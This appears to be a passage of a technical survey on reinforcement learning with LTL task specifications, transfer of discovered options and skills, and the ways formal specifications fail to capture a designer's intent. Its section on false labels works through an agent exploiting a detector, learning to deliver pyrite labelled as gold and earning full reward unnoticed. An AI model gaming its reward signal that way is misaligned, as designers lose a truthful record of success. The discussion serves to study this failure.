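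GenZ-LTL also treats avoidance as a hard constraint. In DeepLTL, a risky shortcut can be worth taking if the chance of getting a reward of 1 sooner outweighs the chance of getting −1. GenZ-LTL separately estimates the worst violation the agent will commit from each state. Training aims to maximize reward without any violation wherever a safe policy exists, and to minimize the violation elsewhere.

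The method also simplifies what the agent observes. The ZoneEnv robot has a distance sensor for each colour. GenZ-LTL keeps the readings for the target colour and merges those for all the forbidden colours by taking the shortest distance in each direction. The policy then receives one set of distances to the target and one to forbidden zones, whatever their colours. Anything it learns about reaching b while avoiding c therefore also applies to reaching a while avoiding d. This works only if the observations for different propositions have the same form and can be merged meaningfully.

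Guo and colleagues used eight formulas from the DeepLTL experiments and eight harder ones. Their baselines included RAD-embeddings, which learns a representation of the whole automaton in advance.

| Test formulas | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | RAD-embeddings | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, earlier formulas | 87% | 87% | 90% | 98% |
| LetterWorld, harder formulas | 65% | 76% | 82% | 95% |
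| ZoneEnv, earlier formulas | 88% | 91% | 94% | 99% |
| ZoneEnv, harder formulas | 70% | 87% | 70% | 98% |

DeepLTL scored lower on the earlier LetterWorld formulas here than in its own paper, so these rates are more useful for comparing methods within an experiment than across experiments. The hard constraint made the most difference in tasks that never end. In two such ZoneEnv tasks, GenZ-LTL entered a forbidden zone in 7% and 3% of attempts, compared with 39% and 38% for DeepLTL.

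The drawback is that the agent can't plan ahead. If it fails to reach a subgoal within a time limit, it can switch to another, but it can't undo what it has already done. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore fail at solvable tasks. The coffee option that went to the nearest machine had the same weakness.

### Taking later steps into account

*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri et al., 2026) uses a version of ZoneEnv in which all the green zones disappear when the agent enters a purple one. An agent that has to visit both colours must therefore visit green first, although the formula allows either order. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 51% of attempts, DeepLTL in 90%, and the paper's new method, StructLTL, in 95%. In a longer task with the same rule and four colours, the rates were 13%, 47% and 81%.

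Like DeepLTL, StructLTL gives the policy the whole sequence, but it describes each step more compactly. Suppose any combination of the propositions a, b, c and d can be true at once, and a step requires a without c. DeepLTL represents this step as a set of four combinations, {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}, and has to learn a separate representation for each. StructLTL uses a standard algorithm to find the shortest equivalent formula, a ∧ ¬c, and builds its representation from those of a and c, so what it has learned about a in other tasks carries over. An attention mechanism then adjusts the representation of the current step according to later steps, usually giving more weight to the nearest ones.

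Jackermeier and colleagues tested whether this helps with new combinations in a simulated warehouse, where the agent moves crates and vases between regions. During training, no step required more than two propositions to be true at the same time. The test tasks required three, such as holding a crate and a vase in region A. StructLTL succeeded in 97% of attempts at this task, DeepLTL in 78% and GenZ-LTL in 77%. When the agent also had to put both objects down in region A, the rates were 96%, 4% and 59%. GenZ-LTL ran without its simplified observations, which do not suit the warehouse.

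In the ZoneEnv tasks that did not require planning around the disappearing zones, GenZ-LTL was about as successful as StructLTL and took 3% to 20% fewer steps. But StructLTL, trained on sequences of length two at most, still had high success rates on tasks of length up to twelve.

Giving a subtask's policy the later steps as an input partly resolves the conflict Dietterich described between subtasks that are easy to reuse and subtasks that suit what comes next. The policy can then act differently in each task without learning anything new.

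### New propositions and changed environments

All these methods generalize to new arrangements of known propositions. But an agent trained with "coffee" and "mail" cannot use a formula that mentions "tea", because it has no policy or learned representation for tea.

*PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier et al., 2026) extends the vocabulary by giving propositions parameters. The agent learns one proposition, "at (x, y)", for all locations, and a small network converts the coordinates into part of the goal's representation. The agent can then go to coordinates it never practised. The usual alternative, a grid with a separate proposition for each cell, can require hundreds or thousands of propositions.

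With a simulated four-legged robot, this method succeeded in 95% to nearly 100% of attempts, depending on the task. It almost always failed on its own with a robot arm that had to pick up cubes and move them to set positions, because the arm practically never did so by chance. Success rates rose to 76–97% when Cloete and colleagues added shaping rewards based on rough measures of progress, such as the distance from the gripper to the cube.

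The designers also had to specify which conditions persist. A cube stays in the gripper while the arm moves, so the rewards encourage the arm to grasp the cube before moving to the target. A designer still has to name every type of event in advance and supply a way to detect it. The agent can handle a new location such as "at (7, 3)", but it can handle "has tea" only if it has learned "has" with a parameter that covers tea.

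Changes to the environment are a separate problem. Most of these agents train with objects in random positions, so they can handle a new layout of the same kind. When Guo and colleagues made the zones larger or more numerous, every method did worse, although GenZ-LTL remained the best. These tests changed what was in the environment but not how the agent's actions worked. If the floor became slippery, "get coffee, then reach the office" would still describe the task, but the agent might have to relearn how to walk.

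### Learning what the propositions refer to

The methods so far also assume a correct labelling function. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) have the agent learn this function from images while it learns its policy. During training, the agent receives a formula, the images, and a reward of 1 when it satisfies the formula, −1 when it makes the formula impossible to satisfy, and 0 otherwise.

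A neural network, called the grounder, estimates the probability of each proposition from the current image. The method feeds these estimates into a neural reward machine, which keeps a probability for every machine state:

q′ = Σⱼ pⱼ (q Tⱼ)

Here q lists the current probabilities of the machine states, pⱼ is the probability that proposition j is true, and Tⱼ is the table of transitions for j. The machine then predicts a reward, and the grounder learns from the difference between the predicted and actual rewards.

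Suppose the task is to reach *a* without reaching *c*. For one image, the grounder assigns a probability of 0.2 to *a*, 0.1 to *c* and 0.7 to everything else. If the agent has not yet reached either, the predicted reward is 1 with probability 0.2, −1 with probability 0.1 and 0 with probability 0.7. If the actual reward is 1, training raises the probability of *a* for that image.

A single task may leave the meanings of its symbols ambiguous. If the task is to visit a and b in either order, a grounder that swaps a and b still predicts the right rewards. A second task that mentions only a exposes the mistake. Earlier work on single tasks dealt with this problem by using more frequent rewards, whereas Pannacci and colleagues trained on 10,000 different formulas.

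They compared their method with LTL2Action, which received the true labels, and with an earlier method by Kuo and colleagues that also works without labels. That method builds a network for each formula from smaller networks for its propositions and operators. The table shows the average total reward, where 1 means success in every attempt.

| Tasks | Kuo and colleagues | Learned labels | True labels |
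|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft-like grid, ordered visits | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, with longer sequences than in training | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Minecraft-like grid, sequences with something to avoid | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The same, with longer sequences than in training | −0.02 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| FlatWorld, ordered visits | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FlatWorld, sequences with something to avoid | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

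Agents that had to learn the labels performed almost as well as agents given the true ones. In the grid, the grounder became accurate within the first 5% of training. In FlatWorld, it labelled over 95% of images correctly, even in the avoidance tasks. No agent learned to do those tasks, including the one given true labels, so the difficulty was learning to stay out of the forbidden zones rather than recognizing them.

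The experiments assumed that exactly one proposition was true at a time, and all the propositions concerned the agent's location. The training rewards also depended on the true labels, which were used to determine whether each attempt had satisfied its formula. A simulator can check this automatically, but a robot learning in a real office would need a person or another detector to judge its attempts until the grounder was reliable.

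## How discovered options transfer to new goals and environments

An agent following a new LTL formula can reuse its old policies because each one matches propositions that the designer named. Discovered options have no such names, so an agent with a new task has to work out which of them still help. Which ones do depends on what has changed and on what the agent derived the options from.

### Three kinds of change

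A new goal moves the reward to another place and leaves the rest of the problem unchanged. In the office grid, for example, the coffee might have to go to a different office. A new reward changes how good or bad the states along the way are, for example by adding a penalty for each step on a freshly waxed floor. A new layout, such as a moved wall or a different building, changes where the agent's actions lead. Formally, a new goal is also a new reward, but after a goal change, often only the last part of the route has to change.

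| Change | Options that should still help | Options that may not |
|---|---|---|
| New goal | Options derived from the layout, such as walking to a doorway | Options trained on reward from the old goal |
| New reward | Options whose usual paths are still good | Options that cross states with a new penalty |
| New layout | Options that respond to what the agent senses nearby | Options that store an action for each cell |

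Doorway options and eigenoptions depend only on which cells connect, so they work as well after the goal moves as before. Option-critic trains its options on the task's reward, so some of them may lead to a place that is no longer useful for reaching the goal.

A new reward can make either kind perform badly. A doorway option still ends at the doorway, but it follows the route it learned, even if that route now crosses the waxed floor. The policy for reaching b by walking through c failed in the same way. A new layout can cause more problems. An option that stores actions by cell may send the agent into the new wall, and in another building its cell numbers no longer match the places where it learned those actions.

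### A goal that moves

Bacon and colleagues tested how option-critic adapts to a new goal in the four-rooms grid. The goal was in the east doorway for the first 1,000 episodes, then moved to a random cell in the lower right room. Each episode started in a random cell, and the agent's moves failed a third of the time. Averaged over 350 runs, agents with four and eight options recovered faster from the change than two learners without options, an actor-critic and SARSA (a relative of Q-learning).

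Sutton and colleagues had run a similar experiment with options they designed themselves. The new result suggested that an agent could get the same benefit from options it learned from scratch, without performing worse before the goal moved.

The change was fairly mild, however. The east doorway opens into the lower right room, so an agent that still headed for the old goal ended up close to the new one. The options also kept learning after the goal moved, so the experiment measured how quickly the whole agent recovered rather than how useful the old options were without further learning.

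The faster recovery may also have come from simply having more options. All the agents chose primitive actions with the same very low randomness setting, a temperature of 0.001. At that temperature, SARSA is about 22,000 times as likely to take an action as an alternative whose estimated value is only 0.01 lower, so an agent that has settled on the way to the old goal will rarely try anything else. Liu and Jing found that extra options act as backups when some options get stuck on bad actions, and they could help just as much after the goal moves.

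Liu and Jing kept the goal fixed, so they did not directly test transfer to a new goal. But their result makes the 2016 experiment weak evidence for reusable options. A fairer test would train every agent with enough exploration before moving the goal, and would include an agent with a single option. *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series* (2025) also moves the goal at episode 1,000 and gives its option-critic baselines the same temperature, so those baselines may have the same weakness.

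Options that last longer are not necessarily more reusable. Ammoura and colleagues, whose learned switching cost helped after the target moved in Pinball, also compared five versions of option-critic in the four-rooms environment. The version whose options lasted much longer than the others' also took much longer routes. Their own method switched options less often than the original option-critic, but they found no evidence that its options had specialized in recognizable subtasks.

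Where an option can start seems to matter more. *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer* (2026) compares three kinds of option in a four-rooms transfer test. The agents use the options to build a successor representation, the list of expected future visits. Eigenoptions worked best, and options that led to random places did only slightly worse. Covering options did much worse because each could start in only one state, so the agent could rarely use them.

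Increasing the number of options from four to eight improved transfer sharply, but adding more, up to 32, made little difference. A simpler baseline got much worse with more options, since each one adds a choice for the agent to evaluate.

### What skills can promise for an unknown reward

Skills learned without any reward are meant to prepare an agent for whatever reward it is given later. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach and colleagues analyze how well skills learned by maximizing mutual information can do this.

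The argument describes each policy by how the agent divides its time among the states:

ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Here P(sₜ = s) is the probability of being in s at time t, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. If the reward depends only on the state, then

(1 − γ) × expected return = Σ ρ(s) r(s)

so these shares are all we need to know about a policy to calculate its return.

With three states, each policy's distribution over states is a point on a triangle whose corners represent spending all the time in one state. The agent usually can't reach every point, because moving between states takes time. The points it can reach form a polygon, since any mixture of two achievable distributions is also achievable. With more states, the polygon becomes a polytope, the same kind of shape in more dimensions.

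A reward function defines a direction across this polygon. If a straight line slides across the polygon in that direction, the last point it touches is the best policy. This point is a corner, unless the line last touches a whole edge, which includes two corners. Every reward therefore has an optimal policy at some corner. Each corner is also optimal for some reward, so a complete set of skills would need one for each corner.

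Suppose a building has a left room, a right room and a closet, and the polygon is a triangle with these corners:

| Policy | Left room | Right room | Closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The mutual information between skills and states is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each skill's state distribution from the average distribution across skills. If the agent uses A and B equally often, the average distribution is 45%, 45% and 10%. A and B each diverge from it by 0.45 bits, so the mutual information is 0.45 bits. Policy C diverges from it by only 0.06 bits. Using all three equally often would lower the mutual information to 0.31 bits, so the method leaves C out.

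Now suppose the agent receives a task that rewards only time in the closet. Policy C would earn twice as much reward as A or B, but the agent never learned it. Giving the agent more codes wouldn't help, because the extra codes would produce copies of A and B.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Maximizing mutual information puts every skill at a corner, so each skill is the best policy for some reward. But apart from special cases, it finds at most as many different skills as there are states. The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the number of states. For the two-room grid, with 51 cells and five actions, the limits are 51 skills and about 4 × 10³⁵ corners. Including actions in the mutual information doesn't solve the problem.

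The theorem is most limiting for an agent that picks one skill and keeps using it. A high-level policy that switches between skills can sometimes produce behaviour that no single skill produces, such as going right and then up. But switching won't help if no skill ever takes the action that leads to the closet.

The same paper also proves something more encouraging about the skills' *average* distribution. Suppose an agent starts from some distribution and then adapts to a new reward, at a total cost of

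regret + KL(new distribution ‖ starting distribution)

where regret is the reward it still misses after adapting. The second term charges the agent for moving away from its starting point. If an opponent may choose the reward, the starting point with the lowest worst-case cost is the average over the skills.

In the example, the opponent can make the rewards so large that the agent has to move to the best corner. From the average of A and B, the farthest corner is 0.45 bits away, and any other starting point would be farther from A or B. An agent starting from A alone would have to move 2.1 bits to reach B. Finding skills that are far apart therefore also finds a point in the middle of all the possible policies.

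This guarantee assumes an unrealistically powerful form of adaptation, in which the agent moves directly from one distribution of states to another without collecting data or discovering which actions produce the new distribution. A real agent adjusts the parameters of its policy, and a small change in where it spends its time may require a large change in those parameters. The theorem gives a reason to expect skills to be a useful starting point for learning, but no estimate of how much experience they will save.

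An alternative is to learn options from several tasks, so that the agent is better prepared for later rewards. Klissarov and colleagues describe MODAC, in which an inner loop trains each option on its own reward and an outer loop adjusts those rewards and the termination functions based on how much task reward the agent earns. This approach relies on future tasks resembling the training tasks, rather than trying to prepare the agent for any possible reward.

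### Options in the agent's own frame of reference

To transfer to a new layout, an option needs states described by what the agent senses instead of by grid coordinates. For example, an option learned for reaching a doorway at cell (5, 3) leads to the wrong place in a building whose doorway is at (8, 2). An option that uses the agent's sensors to move toward the nearest open door would work in both buildings.

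In *Building Portable Options* (2007), Konidaris and Barto distinguished two ways to describe an agent's situation, problem-space and agent-space. Problem-space describes the particular task, for example by cell coordinates. Agent-space consists of features that are present in every task and always mean the same thing, such as the distance to an object in front of the agent. Options learned in agent-space can carry over to a task with a different problem-space, but in a new building the agent still has to learn which door to go through.

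Portable options usually involve some human design even when the agent discovers them itself, because someone has to choose features that keep their meaning across tasks. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) try to reduce this work in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, which they posted in 2026 after completing the research in 2021. Their agent describes its situation by predicting outcomes, which are events that matter for reward and mean the same in every task. It treats two places in different buildings as the same situation if its predictions for them match.

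A whole policy defined this way transfers only to situations that both tasks share. If the new building contains a situation that the old one lacked, the policy does not specify an action there. Vereecken and colleagues therefore transfer shorter skills, which need to match only part of the task, and let the agent learn how to combine them. These skills, learned from demonstrations, considerably sped up learning in tasks the agent had never seen.

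Ignoring the agent's location can also remove information the agent needs. Suppose two doorways look identical to the agent's sensors, but turning left leads to the coffee machine after one and to a dead end after the other. An option that uses only these sensor readings has no basis for turning left after one doorway and not the other. Vereecken and colleagues give an abstract version of this example, in which merging two states makes the result of an action depend on what the agent did earlier, so the new description no longer has the Markov property.

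### Recent tests in unseen places

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* tests eigenoptions learned from screen images. Its agent, Wayfarer, trains a neural network to approximate the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, then learns two options for each, one that raises its value and one that lowers it. The same network is also trained to predict the agent's action from the screens before and after it, which encourages the network to represent what the agent can control and leave out things like a countdown timer.

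Lintunen and Machado, who developed Wayfarer, took a copy of the agent after 0.4% of its training on *Montezuma's Revenge*, when it had seen only the first room. They placed it in other rooms without further training. One option moved the character right and down ladders, as it had in the first room. Another moved left using ropes, and in a new room it also used a pole that looked like a rope. Both options avoided the skulls that kill the character.

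Wayfarer's options take the screen image as input, so they may have transferred to the unseen layout because they respond to ladders and ropes wherever these appear. An eigenoption stored as a table of cells could not have transferred to it. The researchers call their evidence anecdotal, and they selected the two options for the demonstration. The demonstration shows that discovered options can transfer to an unseen layout, but not how often they do.

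In a separate experiment on ten difficult Atari games, the median score after 100 million frames was 2.51 times as high with options as without them, but the mean was only 1.21 times as high. These figures combine all the benefits of options, including exploration within familiar rooms.

In one run of *Montezuma's Revenge*, Wayfarer used options heavily soon after entering a new room, then relied more on primitive actions as the room became familiar. An option can be valuable to such an agent without being part of the final policy, as long as it produces good enough experience for the agent to learn something better.

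*Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026) reports a cleaner but narrower test. Its agent, AgentOWL, learns options together with a model that predicts their effects. In a block-stacking task, a red block and a green block each start in one of four positions, giving 16 layouts. After training on 15 of them, the agent succeeded in all 100 attempts on the remaining one. The training layouts had included each block in each position, so only the combination was new.

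The same agent also had to play the game *Private Eye* from a new starting point. It learned one extra option for getting back to the original start, and could then reach its targets by combining that option with its old ones, with no further training. When a change affects only the beginning of a task, one new option may be enough to make the old ones useful again.

### Policy sketches and option-critic compared

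The scores from these tests can't show whether discovered options transfer better than specified subtasks, because the LTL agents in the previous section had to satisfy formulas, while Wayfarer had to score points in video games. In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) trained both kinds of agent on the same tasks.

A policy sketch is a list of named steps. In a crafting game, for example, the sketches for making planks and making sticks both begin with "get wood". The names are only symbols to the agent. Nobody tells it what wood looks like, rewards it for getting any, or signals when the step is complete. The shared name indicates only that the two tasks begin with the same step.

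The agent keeps one small neural network, or subpolicy, for each name. It runs the first subpolicy in the sketch until that subpolicy chooses a special "stop" action, then moves on to the next. The only reward comes at the end of the task. The training update for the subpolicy with name b is proportional to

Σ [∂ log π_b(a | s)/∂θ_b] (q − c(s))

where the sum runs over all the steps on which that subpolicy acted, in every task. The number q is the return that followed, and c(s) is the return the agent usually gets from that state in that task. The update makes an action more likely if it led to a better result than usual.

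Because the same "get wood" subpolicy has to work in several tasks, training favours behaviour that helps in all of them, such as collecting wood. Each task has its own estimate c(s), since the same wood may lead to a high reward in one task and a low one in another. Andreas and colleagues started with short sketches and added longer ones once the agent did well. An agent that began with a four- or five-step task would almost never find the reward by chance.

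Two four-step tasks were held back from training and used to test the agent in two ways. In the zero-shot test, the agent received a sketch for the new task and had to follow it without further training. In the adaptation test, it received no sketch and had to learn by trial and error which subpolicies to run. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, with sketch | New tasks, no sketch |
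|---|---|---|---|
| Policy sketches | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Option-critic | 0.47 | not applicable | 0.42 |
| One policy with the sketch as input | 0.49 | 0.01 | not applicable |
| A separate policy for each task | 0.44 | not applicable | 0.01 |

Option-critic could not be tested zero-shot because its options have no names for a sketch to refer to. In the adaptation test, it did far better than the agent with a separate policy for each task, so its options transferred something useful. Most of its disadvantage relative to policy sketches was already present on the training tasks, where it scored 0.42 points lower, compared with 0.34 points lower on the new tasks.

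The agent trained with sketches did almost as well on new tasks without a sketch as with one. Once it had learned good subpolicies, it could find the right order for itself. In this experiment, the designer helped mainly by getting the agent to learn reusable subpolicies, and much less by ordering them for new tasks.

The comparison is unequal because the sketches contained information that option-critic never received: the number of steps in each training task, their order, and which steps recurred in other tasks. This information was useful only with separate subpolicies shared across tasks. A single policy that took the whole sketch as input scored 0.01 on the new tasks.

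Option-critic was also an early method, and Andreas and colleagues used a 2015 version. Later researchers found the faults in its termination and exploration described earlier. Many option learners have appeared since, including internal reinforcement learning, which recovers the steps from unlabelled demonstrations. We therefore can't infer from the 2017 scores how a current discovery method would do, particularly if it had demonstrations of the same tasks.

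Policy sketches do not always transfer this well. They scored near zero in the option-machine experiments. Two held-out tasks from one crafting game are too few to establish a general transfer rate for either method.

Sketches can list instrumental steps as well as definitional ones. Andreas and colleagues also trained agents in a maze with keys and locked doors, similar to the one Konidaris and Barto had used for portable options. Each sketch listed the directions to travel from room to room. These steps were instrumental because the route always worked but sometimes wasn't the shortest, so an agent following the sketch could miss a better one.

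### Doorways set by hand

In a more recent comparison, the agent did better when it learned where to end its options. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Johnson and Weitzenfeld trained a simulated robot to cross a four-rooms maze using option-critic with four options. They ran the version with learned endings five times, and did the same with a version in which they made every option end at the doorways and the goal.

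| Where options end | Steps until learning levelled off | Final path length |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by the agent | 163,815 | 32.4 |
| Set by hand | 350,398 | 43.4 |

The agent with learned endings needed less than half as much experience and found a shorter path. In the study's other experiments, the standard agent averaged about 113,000 to 175,000 steps in this maze, so chance differences between runs probably don't explain the gap.

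Johnson and Weitzenfeld's agent explored largely by trying different options, and it could choose a new one only when the current one ended. With endings fixed at the doorways, it might have to cross a whole room before trying another. The learned endings came more often, which gave the agent more chances to explore. Johnson and Weitzenfeld do not conclude that it found better subgoals.

They also varied a term in the training update that makes options last longer, and the results support this explanation. The agent learned fastest with the term set to 0, needing about 92,000 steps. Its options lasted 1.03 steps on average, so it could choose a new one after almost every step. At the highest setting, options lasted about 33 steps and learning had not levelled off after 500,000 steps.

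The researchers also changed only where the options ended. HRM rewards an agent when a reward machine changes state, but the robot received no such reward for reaching a doorway, so the hand-set version lacked the usual benefit of a specified subtask. The robot had one start and one goal throughout, so neither version had to transfer anything. The results are a reason not to force an agent to keep to long options while it is still exploring, however the options' endpoints were chosen.

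## Where a specification carries the designer's intent and where it fails

Reusing a subtask helps the designer only if the subtask was part of what they wanted. Formal specifications look strong on this point, because the designer states the task outright and the agent does not have to guess it. The case for them rests on four premises:

1. The designer can write a formula that matches the requirement they have in mind.
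2. The labels are true exactly when the designer would call them true.
3. The agent learns to satisfy the formula.
4. Any behaviour that satisfies the formula is acceptable to the designer.

If all four hold, the agent does what the designer wanted. But each can fail while the others hold. For example, a formula may translate the designer's sentence perfectly even though the sentence left something out.

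### Writing the formula

The correct formula for the coffee task is ◇(coffee ∧ ◇office) ∧ □¬decoration. A designer could easily write this instead:

◇coffee ∧ ◇office ∧ □¬decoration

The formula "eventually get coffee and eventually reach the office" allows the two events in either order, although in English it sounds like a delivery. Suppose the office is two steps from the start and the only coffee machine is four steps beyond it. The agent passes the office on step 2, picks up the coffee on step 6 and collects its reward of 1. The episode then ends with the coffee undelivered. In a building where the agent reaches the coffee machine first, the same formula produces correct deliveries, so a designer who tested it only there would see nothing wrong.

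Mistakes like this are common even among people who have studied LTL. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a roboticist introducing LTL in a talk made an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They first collected questions and answers from 90 students on a logic course, then tested three more groups. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

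| Participants | Writing a formula from English | Explaining a formula in English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students who reasoned aloud | 47% | 24% |

The most common writing error was to leave out "always". Writing ¬decoration instead of □¬decoration forbids the agent from standing on a decoration at the first moment, but allows it afterwards. Other participants made the mistake in the coffee formula above, putting an event outside the brackets that determined when it should happen relative to other events. Greenman and colleagues use a formula of the same shape, "eventually red and eventually green", as a quiz question in their slides.

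These rates probably overstate how often people get an ordinary formula wrong, because the researchers picked questions that other students had already struggled with. Some of the English was also ambiguous. "Blue will turn on" can mean that the blue light is on at some point, or that it switches from off to on. The researchers also asked the largest group to check only the grammar of its formulas. A tool that showed what a formula permits might have caught some of the errors.

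### Checking a formula by reading it

Language models can now write formal specifications for short, clear commands with few errors, but someone still has to check the result. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people do this by asking 62 adults, some with training in formal methods, to judge specifications for a simulated game of capture the flag. The specifications used signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can express time limits and measured quantities. For each one, participants decided whether every plan that satisfied it would win the game for the blue team.

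On average, participants judged 45% of the cases correctly. Half of the specifications were valid, so approving all of them would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned toward approval, so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, when they needed to rule out every losing plan.

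People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident when wrong as when right. The experiment also compared the raw formula, an indented English version and a decision tree. Participants preferred the English version, but it did not make them significantly more accurate.

The task was new to everyone, and an engineer who knows a system well might do better. Practice alone may not be enough, though. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, tried active learning, a standard teaching method. Average accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between participants who had active learning, those who had it with feedback, and those who had neither. Researchers often describe formal specifications as easy for people to interpret, but Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that made such claims and found that none had tested them on people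 other than the authors.

### Rewards for false labels

Even when the formula is right, a reward machine can give a reward for events that didn't happen, because its input is a list of labels and it gives the reward whenever the right ones appear.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) describes a robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, which is worthless. It has an estimate of the probability that each cell contains gold, and for one pyrite cell this estimate is 0.6. If the robot treats any probability above 0.5 as gold, it will dig up pyrite there and carry on as if it had succeeded.

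The harm this does depends on where the reward comes from. Li and colleagues assume that the robot receives the true reward during training, so a robot that delivers pyrite earns nothing and can learn to dig elsewhere.

A designer without access to the truth might instead calculate the reward from the detector's labels. Suppose the robot can deliver pyrite in 4 steps and real gold in 8. With γ = 0.9, the discounted label-based rewards are 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 and 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, so the robot learns to deliver pyrite. It earns a reward of 1 in every episode, and the mistake doesn't show up anywhere in its training record. Better exploration makes the problem worse because the robot becomes more likely to find the false label that is easiest to trigger. Similarly, an office robot could learn to use a tea machine that its camera labels "coffee".

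Keeping a probability for each machine state, as the robot-arm agents described earlier did, helps only if the agent combines the evidence correctly. Suppose the robot gives a cell a 0.3 chance of yielding gold and treats every dig there as a fresh chance. After n digs, it believes it has gold with probability

1 − 0.7ⁿ

which is 0.83 after five digs. But the cell either yields gold or it doesn't, so the probability should still be 0.3. Li and colleagues warn that correlated errors of this kind can lead to unintended or dangerous behaviour. One of their methods avoids the problem by training a model to estimate the machine state directly from the agent's whole history. In their experiments, agents could still use a reward machine's structure to learn faster and earn more reward when the labels were uncertain.

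Wrong labels also cause trouble when the agent has to infer the reward machine itself. If the machine must fit every trace, one false label can force the learner to add a step that the task does not contain. The method in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* instead attaches a penalty to each trace and looks for the machine with the lowest value of

length of the machine's description + penalties for the traces it does not fit

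The learner prioritizes traces whose labels are fairly certain and can leave those with doubtful labels unexplained. Agents trained this way performed about as well as agents with handwritten machines and outperformed agents that used a recurrent neural network to remember the past.

In this method, the agent observes at every step whether the episode has ended and whether it has reached the goal. Li and colleagues likewise rely on the true reward, and Pannacci and colleagues use true rewards to teach their agents what the labels mean. All three results show that an agent can cope with a poor detector if its training also uses a more reliable signal of success. They do not cover the case where the detector is the designer's only evidence of success.

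### Discounted reward and the probability of success

An agent trained on discounted reward may not maximize its chance of satisfying the formula, even when the formula is right and the labels are accurate, as in the earlier choice between a fast, risky delivery and a slower, safe one.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that choosing the rewards carefully cannot always prevent this. Even for the simple goal "eventually reach b", there are environments where no reward machine and discount factor chosen in advance will make the agent maximize the probability of reaching b for every possible set of transition probabilities.

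Their proof compares two actions. The first usually reaches the goal at once but occasionally fails for good. The second leads to a waiting state, which the agent leaves for the goal with a small probability at each step, so it is certain to get there eventually. Suppose the first action succeeds with probability 0.99 and the chance of leaving the waiting state is 0.001 per step. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.9, the first action is worth 0.99 and the second about 0.009. The agent therefore chooses the first, although the second is more likely to satisfy the formula.

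A discount factor closer to 1 would correct this case, but for any fixed discount factor, a slow enough waiting room would bring the problem back. Maximizing the long-run average reward avoids the problem for goals of the form "eventually reach" and "always avoid".

### Guarantees from finite data

Limited experience remains a problem even when the objective changes. The standard guarantee is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The designer picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After N samples, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. N may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

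Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense, in every environment, if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. "Deliver the coffee within 100 steps" meets this condition. "Eventually deliver the coffee" does not, because an agent that has failed so far might still succeed later, and neither does "never break a decoration", because an agent that has broken none so far might still break one later. Alur and colleagues independently proved the negative result for the last two kinds of goal.

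A room with two buttons shows why. Each press of one button opens a door to the goal with probability p, and each press of the other opens a door to a trap with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The best policy is to keep pressing the right button, which succeeds with probability 1. But until a door opens, the agent has no evidence about which button is which and can only guess. The chance that it sees a door open in N presses is

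1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The chance of seeing the event at least once in 1,000 presses is about 63% if p is 0.001 but only 0.1% if p is one in a million. Yang and colleagues show that the agent needs at least log(2δ) / log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.1, that is about 1,600 samples in the first case and 1.6 million in the second. An agent that doesn't know p cannot tell how many samples are enough. In their experiments with existing LTL algorithms on this problem, the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell.

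A designer can restore a guarantee by adding a deadline, so that a fixed number of steps is enough to determine whether the formula is satisfied. This changes the task, but often in a way the designer would accept, since people who want coffee usually want it within a limited time.

Another way is to supply information about the environment. Earlier algorithms need the smallest nonzero transition probability, which a designer who built the simulator may know. In the four-rooms grid, it is 1/9. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses the recurrence time T instead. This is roughly how long a run must be to show how the agent will behave forever. More exactly, a run of T steps must, with probability at least 1 − ε, twice visit every state in some group that the agent can never leave.

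The algorithm treats an action as unknown until the agent has tried it a set number of times in a given state. Until then, the agent plans as if the action led straight to success, which encourages it to try the action. The algorithm stops when the agent's best plan no longer relies on an unknown action. The number of samples grows polynomially with T and the other quantities.

If the designer knows only the smallest transition probability, p_min, Perez and colleagues give an upper limit for T in an environment with n states under a fixed policy:

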